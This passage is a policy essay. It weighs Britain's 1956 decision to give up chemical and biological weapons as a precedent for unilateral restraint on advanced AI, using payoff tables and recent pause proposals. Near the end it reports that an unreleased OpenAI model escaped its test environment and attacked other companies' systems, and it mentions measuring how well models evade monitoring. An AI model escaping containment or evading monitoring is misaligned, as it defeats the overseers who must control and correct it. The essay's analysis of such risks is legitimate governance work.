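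By August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that Moscow might accept a separate biological treaty, which it had resisted. A year later the two superpowers submitted identical drafts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Nixon's announcement helped, but Bidgood and Revill also point to the Soviet quarrel with China, the cost of the arms race and both sides' interest in more important talks on nuclear missiles. The final text was weaker than Britain had wanted. For example, negotiators dropped the ban on offensive research that Britain had sought.

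The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 but violated it by secretly running a very large biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992, after the Soviet state had collapsed. American openness had not persuaded the Soviet military, whose opinion mattered most. According to a senior Russian academic cited by Bidgood and Revill, the military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. If so, some Soviet officers may have thought they were matching a hidden American programme.

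The convention had no inspection system that could have corrected either side. Its entry into force encouraged a belief in Britain and the United States that biological defence needed less money. Britain moved the Microbiological Research Establishment from the defence ministry to civilian control in 1979, while the Soviet programme continued.

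## Is it a good precedent for unilateral restraint on AI?

People who want to stop or slow advanced AI usually cite treaties as precedents, and a short search found no writer who cites Britain's 1956 decision in an argument about AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against AI far more capable than people, borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the protocol on blinding laser weapons. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* adds the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, but cautions that such analogies show only that states have done similar things before.

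British politicians overlook the case too. Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, wants Britain to lead a moratorium. His *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* mentions Britain's part in negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention but not its earlier decision to give up the weapons. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, draws his lessons from nuclear weapons.

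The nearest thing to a citation of the British case is one line in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. The list covers technologies that people passed up despite having reason to want them. It includes chemical and biological weapons "in some countries and at some times" among plausible cases that the group has not investigated, but does not name Britain.

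Anyone who looked up the British case would probably first find a simplified account that makes it seem a much better precedent than it is. Geoff Hoon, then Defence Secretary, told Parliament that Britain "gave up its offensive biological and chemical weapons capabilities in the 1950s" (Hansard (2003)), which sounds as if a state with two working arsenals chose to disarm.

### Maas's case for forgotten restraint

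In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas argues that states and inventors have held back from promising technologies far more often than people remember, which is a good reason to study obscure cases like this one. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

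Maas thinks people undercount such cases because arms races are more memorable than weapons that nobody built. He also thinks that when a state drops a technology, people tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had. They therefore overlook decisions that governments made because of risk, cost or moral concern.

Britain fits the first half of this argument well, since ministers kept the decision secret and historians had to piece it together from files. It fits the second half less well, because by the 1990s ministers were describing the decision as unilateral abandonment, while their officials had files suggesting that the motive was largely economic. A reader who relied on the ministers would credit Britain with too much principle, the opposite of the mistake Maas warns about.

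Maas also names conditions that seem to have helped actors hold back without an agreement. The technology had a long, uncertain path to any payoff and no profitable uses along the way. One institution firmly controlled it, or the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or missing for AI.

The uncertain payoff describes Britain's biological programme almost perfectly. It describes sarin less well, because the pilot plant worked and the doubt was about how useful the weapons would be in a war. But neither programme earned any money, so abandoning the half-built sarin factory in 1956 saved the government money. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model while they develop the next. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the three months to June 2026 and its rival Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business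 outlet Yicai. A company that stopped would lose that income as well as any larger eventual payoff.

Britain's weapons programme also had a single owner, the state, which ran Porton Down and Nancekuke. One committee of ministers could refuse to pay for a factory. Even then, officials took more than a decade to carry out the decision to abandon the weapons. No committee has that kind of control over AI, which several companies in competing countries are developing.

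Public aversion is harder to judge. People had associated gas with the trenches since the First World War, but they did not know about the plan, so they could not protest against it. Public aversion may be the condition that AI comes closest to meeting. In 2025, Browne was one of more than 800 prominent figures who called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents.

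### The AI Impacts test

AI Impacts sets a harder test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others. The group wants to know when ethical concerns, or risks to people who have no say, can overcome a strong incentive. A government that drops a weapon because it costs too much would not meet this test.

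By that standard, the 1956 decision mostly fails. Ministers did not expect to gain much from nerve agent weapons once they had hydrogen bombs, and the costs they worried about were Britain's own. The Chiefs of Staff valued the weapons more highly, so Britain had some temptation to keep them, but the Chiefs did not make the decision. If King is right that Anthony Eden's personal views mattered, concern for the victims of gas may have played some part. The biological programme meets the standard even less well, because it never produced a bomb that Britain could have been tempted to keep.

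The years after 1963 are a closer precedent, because ministers had by then decided that they wanted a retaliatory capability and still went without it. But they seem to have done so because they gave other spending priority.

AI Impacts' own examples have a similar weakness. The group has studied geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines, and it puts the value at stake as high as trillions of dollars. But its paper *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says it is often unclear who could have captured that value. For instance, faster COVID vaccines would have saved many lives without necessarily earning Pfizer much more. Britain was in a similar position, since its NATO allies would have shared the benefit of deterring a Soviet gas attack. American gas also already provided some of that deterrence at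 no cost to Britain.

### Why the payoffs matter

A simple example with invented numbers shows why the value of the weapon matters so much. Suppose two rival states both have nuclear weapons, and each must decide whether to build chemical weapons as well.

Building the weapons costs 4 units. Having them is worth 2 units against a rival without them and 3 against a rival with them, where they also allow retaliation in kind. Both values are low because nuclear weapons already serve much of the same purpose. A rival's chemical weapons do 3 units of harm.

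If the rival has no weapons, a state that builds them gains 2 but loses 4 in building them, for a net loss of 2, while a state that holds back loses nothing. If the rival has weapons, a state that holds back loses 3. A state that builds also loses 3, recovers 3 through deterrence and loses 4 in building, for a net loss of 4. Holding back is therefore better whatever the rival does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy.

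A state in this position needs no treaty, inspections or trust, and faces no competitive pressure, because nothing its rival does would change its best choice. If ministers saw chemical weapons roughly this way in 1956, their decision is weak evidence about whether a state can hold back when a rival's progress gives it a reason to compete.

The example can also describe the 1963 reversal. If the value of chemical weapons against an armed rival rises from 3 to 5, a state that builds them loses 2 and one that holds back still loses 3. Building now makes sense if the rival has the weapons, as British ministers believed the Soviet Union did.

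People claim far higher stakes for advanced AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states might bid for dominance through AI, and expect rivals to respond with sabotage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let one country get its way in every area indefinitely. They stress that this may not be possible, but a government could still act on the fear of it.

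Suppose being the only state with advanced AI is worth 10 and being the only one without it is worth −8. Building still subtracts 4. It also creates a risk that people lose control of the AI, with an expected harm to each state of 2 if one builds and 4 if both do. The table shows the results for one state. Its last column assumes a much greater danger, with an expected harm of 100 to each state whether one builds or both.

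| | Chemical weapons | AI, moderate danger | AI, extreme danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state builds | −2 | 4 | −94 |
| Only the rival builds | −3 | −10 | −108 |
| Both build | −4 | −8 | −104 |

When the danger is moderate, each state does better by building whatever its rival does, even though both end up worse off than if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a state that held back alone would do worst of all. The threat of sabotage could change this. If it cut the value of being ahead from 10 to 5, a state that built alone would lose 1, so it would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did.

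The last column is closer to what campaigners for a ban believe. Browne writes that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control, and Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, says the same of AI that could wipe out humanity. On these numbers, they are right that no state should want to build first. But if its rival will build anyway, a state does slightly better by building too than by holding back alone, so each needs some assurance that the other will hold back. This changes only if a second project adds more than 4 units to the danger, in which case holding back is best whatever the rival does.

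The disagreement is therefore partly about facts. A government that believes the last column has a selfish reason to hold back, as Britain did in 1956, while one that believes the middle column will compete and may see the campaigners' warnings as an attempt to slow it down.

### The radiological comparison

This literature does cover radiological weapons, which Britain had dropped by 1955. Maas lists them among the technologies that states gave up, noting that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all did so.

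The abandonment of radiological weapons is easier to explain than that of chemical weapons. All three countries had nuclear weapons, which could do more damage and also spread radiation. If each country decided that radiological weapons were not worth having, all three would have dropped them without an agreement, as predicted in the first column of the table.

Britain went without chemical weapons for decades while the United States kept its own and British planners feared a Soviet arsenal. This shows that a state can forgo a weapon even when its main rival may have it. In this respect, chemical weapons are a more useful comparison for AI than radiological weapons, which the rivals gave up too. But Britain had an armed ally and a nuclear deterrent, and a country that fell behind in AI might have no comparable substitute.

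### Changing what restraint is worth

The payoffs depend on people's judgements, which others can influence. Maas suggests that lawyers could do this by affecting how policymakers see AI, what different institutions stand to gain, and where investors in computer hardware put their money. In the middle column, a penalty of 5 units on anyone who builds would make holding back the best choice in every case.

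AI Impacts found similar penalties in its case studies. For example, safety rules made American nuclear power stations about ten times as expensive to build. The geoengineering case shows that even strong norms can give way quickly. Researchers largely avoided the subject until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years.

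Britain's judgement turned against restraint in seven years, with the same party in power throughout, partly because of better nerve agents. An AI company or government that held back because it thought a technology had little value could change its mind just as fast after a technical advance.

Who makes the decision also matters. The armed services wanted chemical weapons, but ministers controlled the money and had other uses for it. AI Impacts sees a similar separation in safety regulators, who get the blame when they approve something that goes wrong but little credit when it goes well. An AI company that regulates itself has no such separation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) gives a related reason not to let the industry police itself, which is that regulation shapes what companies find worth doing. The British case supports him, since the services would have bought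 the weapons if the choice had been theirs.

Norms may still be insufficient for AI. They vary between countries, and the Soviet biological programme shows that a government can break one in secret. AI Impacts adds that the risk from most past technologies grew with the amount built, so two nuclear power stations are about twice as worrying as one. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, a norm that stopped most developers would not be enough.

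### Restraint in the current debate

Browne's proposal is the closest to what Britain did in the 1950s. He wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence on its own soil first and then build a coalition for a global ban. As in 1956, Britain would give up something its main ally was still pursuing. The ban would require some sacrifice, because Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, is based in Britain. But the ban would be public, so other countries could at least see it and copy it.

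Hunt puts more weight on international agreement. He reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries also paused. British ministers in 1956 did not make giving up their weapons conditional on other countries doing the same, because they did not need to.

Patell and Guest mean something different by restraint. In their proposal, the United States would still build powerful AI but would convince its rivals that it would not use the technology to threaten their survival. They doubt that promises alone would work, since a state planning to dominate others would make the same promises while it waited for the power to do so. Private assurances are especially weak because a state gives up nothing by making them. They also warn that a state's intentions can change when its leaders or its power change. Britain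 is a good example, since a rival that had somehow learned of its 1956 decision and relied on it would have been wrong about British policy by 1963.

AI companies have taken some steps alone, but most of these don't weaken their position in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. To limit the pace of progress, his plan relies on coordination between companies and governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He says Anthropic would stop, however, if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

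OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to Yicai, the halt lasted two weeks, but the largest planned training run stayed on hold after other work resumed. This looks more like resisting temptation than anything Britain did in 1956, because OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue and its investors wanted faster growth. But the pause was brief, and a model that attacks other companies' systems is also a danger to its maker. Some observers suspected that OpenAI was using safety to explain a disappointing training run. Outsiders could not easily tell whether this was true, and historians have the same difficulty with Britain's motives.

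OpenAI does not want to keep restraining itself alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but propose that companies agree on limits to how far it can exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and that OpenAI says a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

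The companies would also need to agree on what to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but objected that the score doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model on perplexity but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

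Kaplan also argues that companies could make their scores look worse without weakening their models, and that a limit on the first stage would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Britain's ministers had something much simpler to control, which was whether a sarin factory existed. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that broke it.
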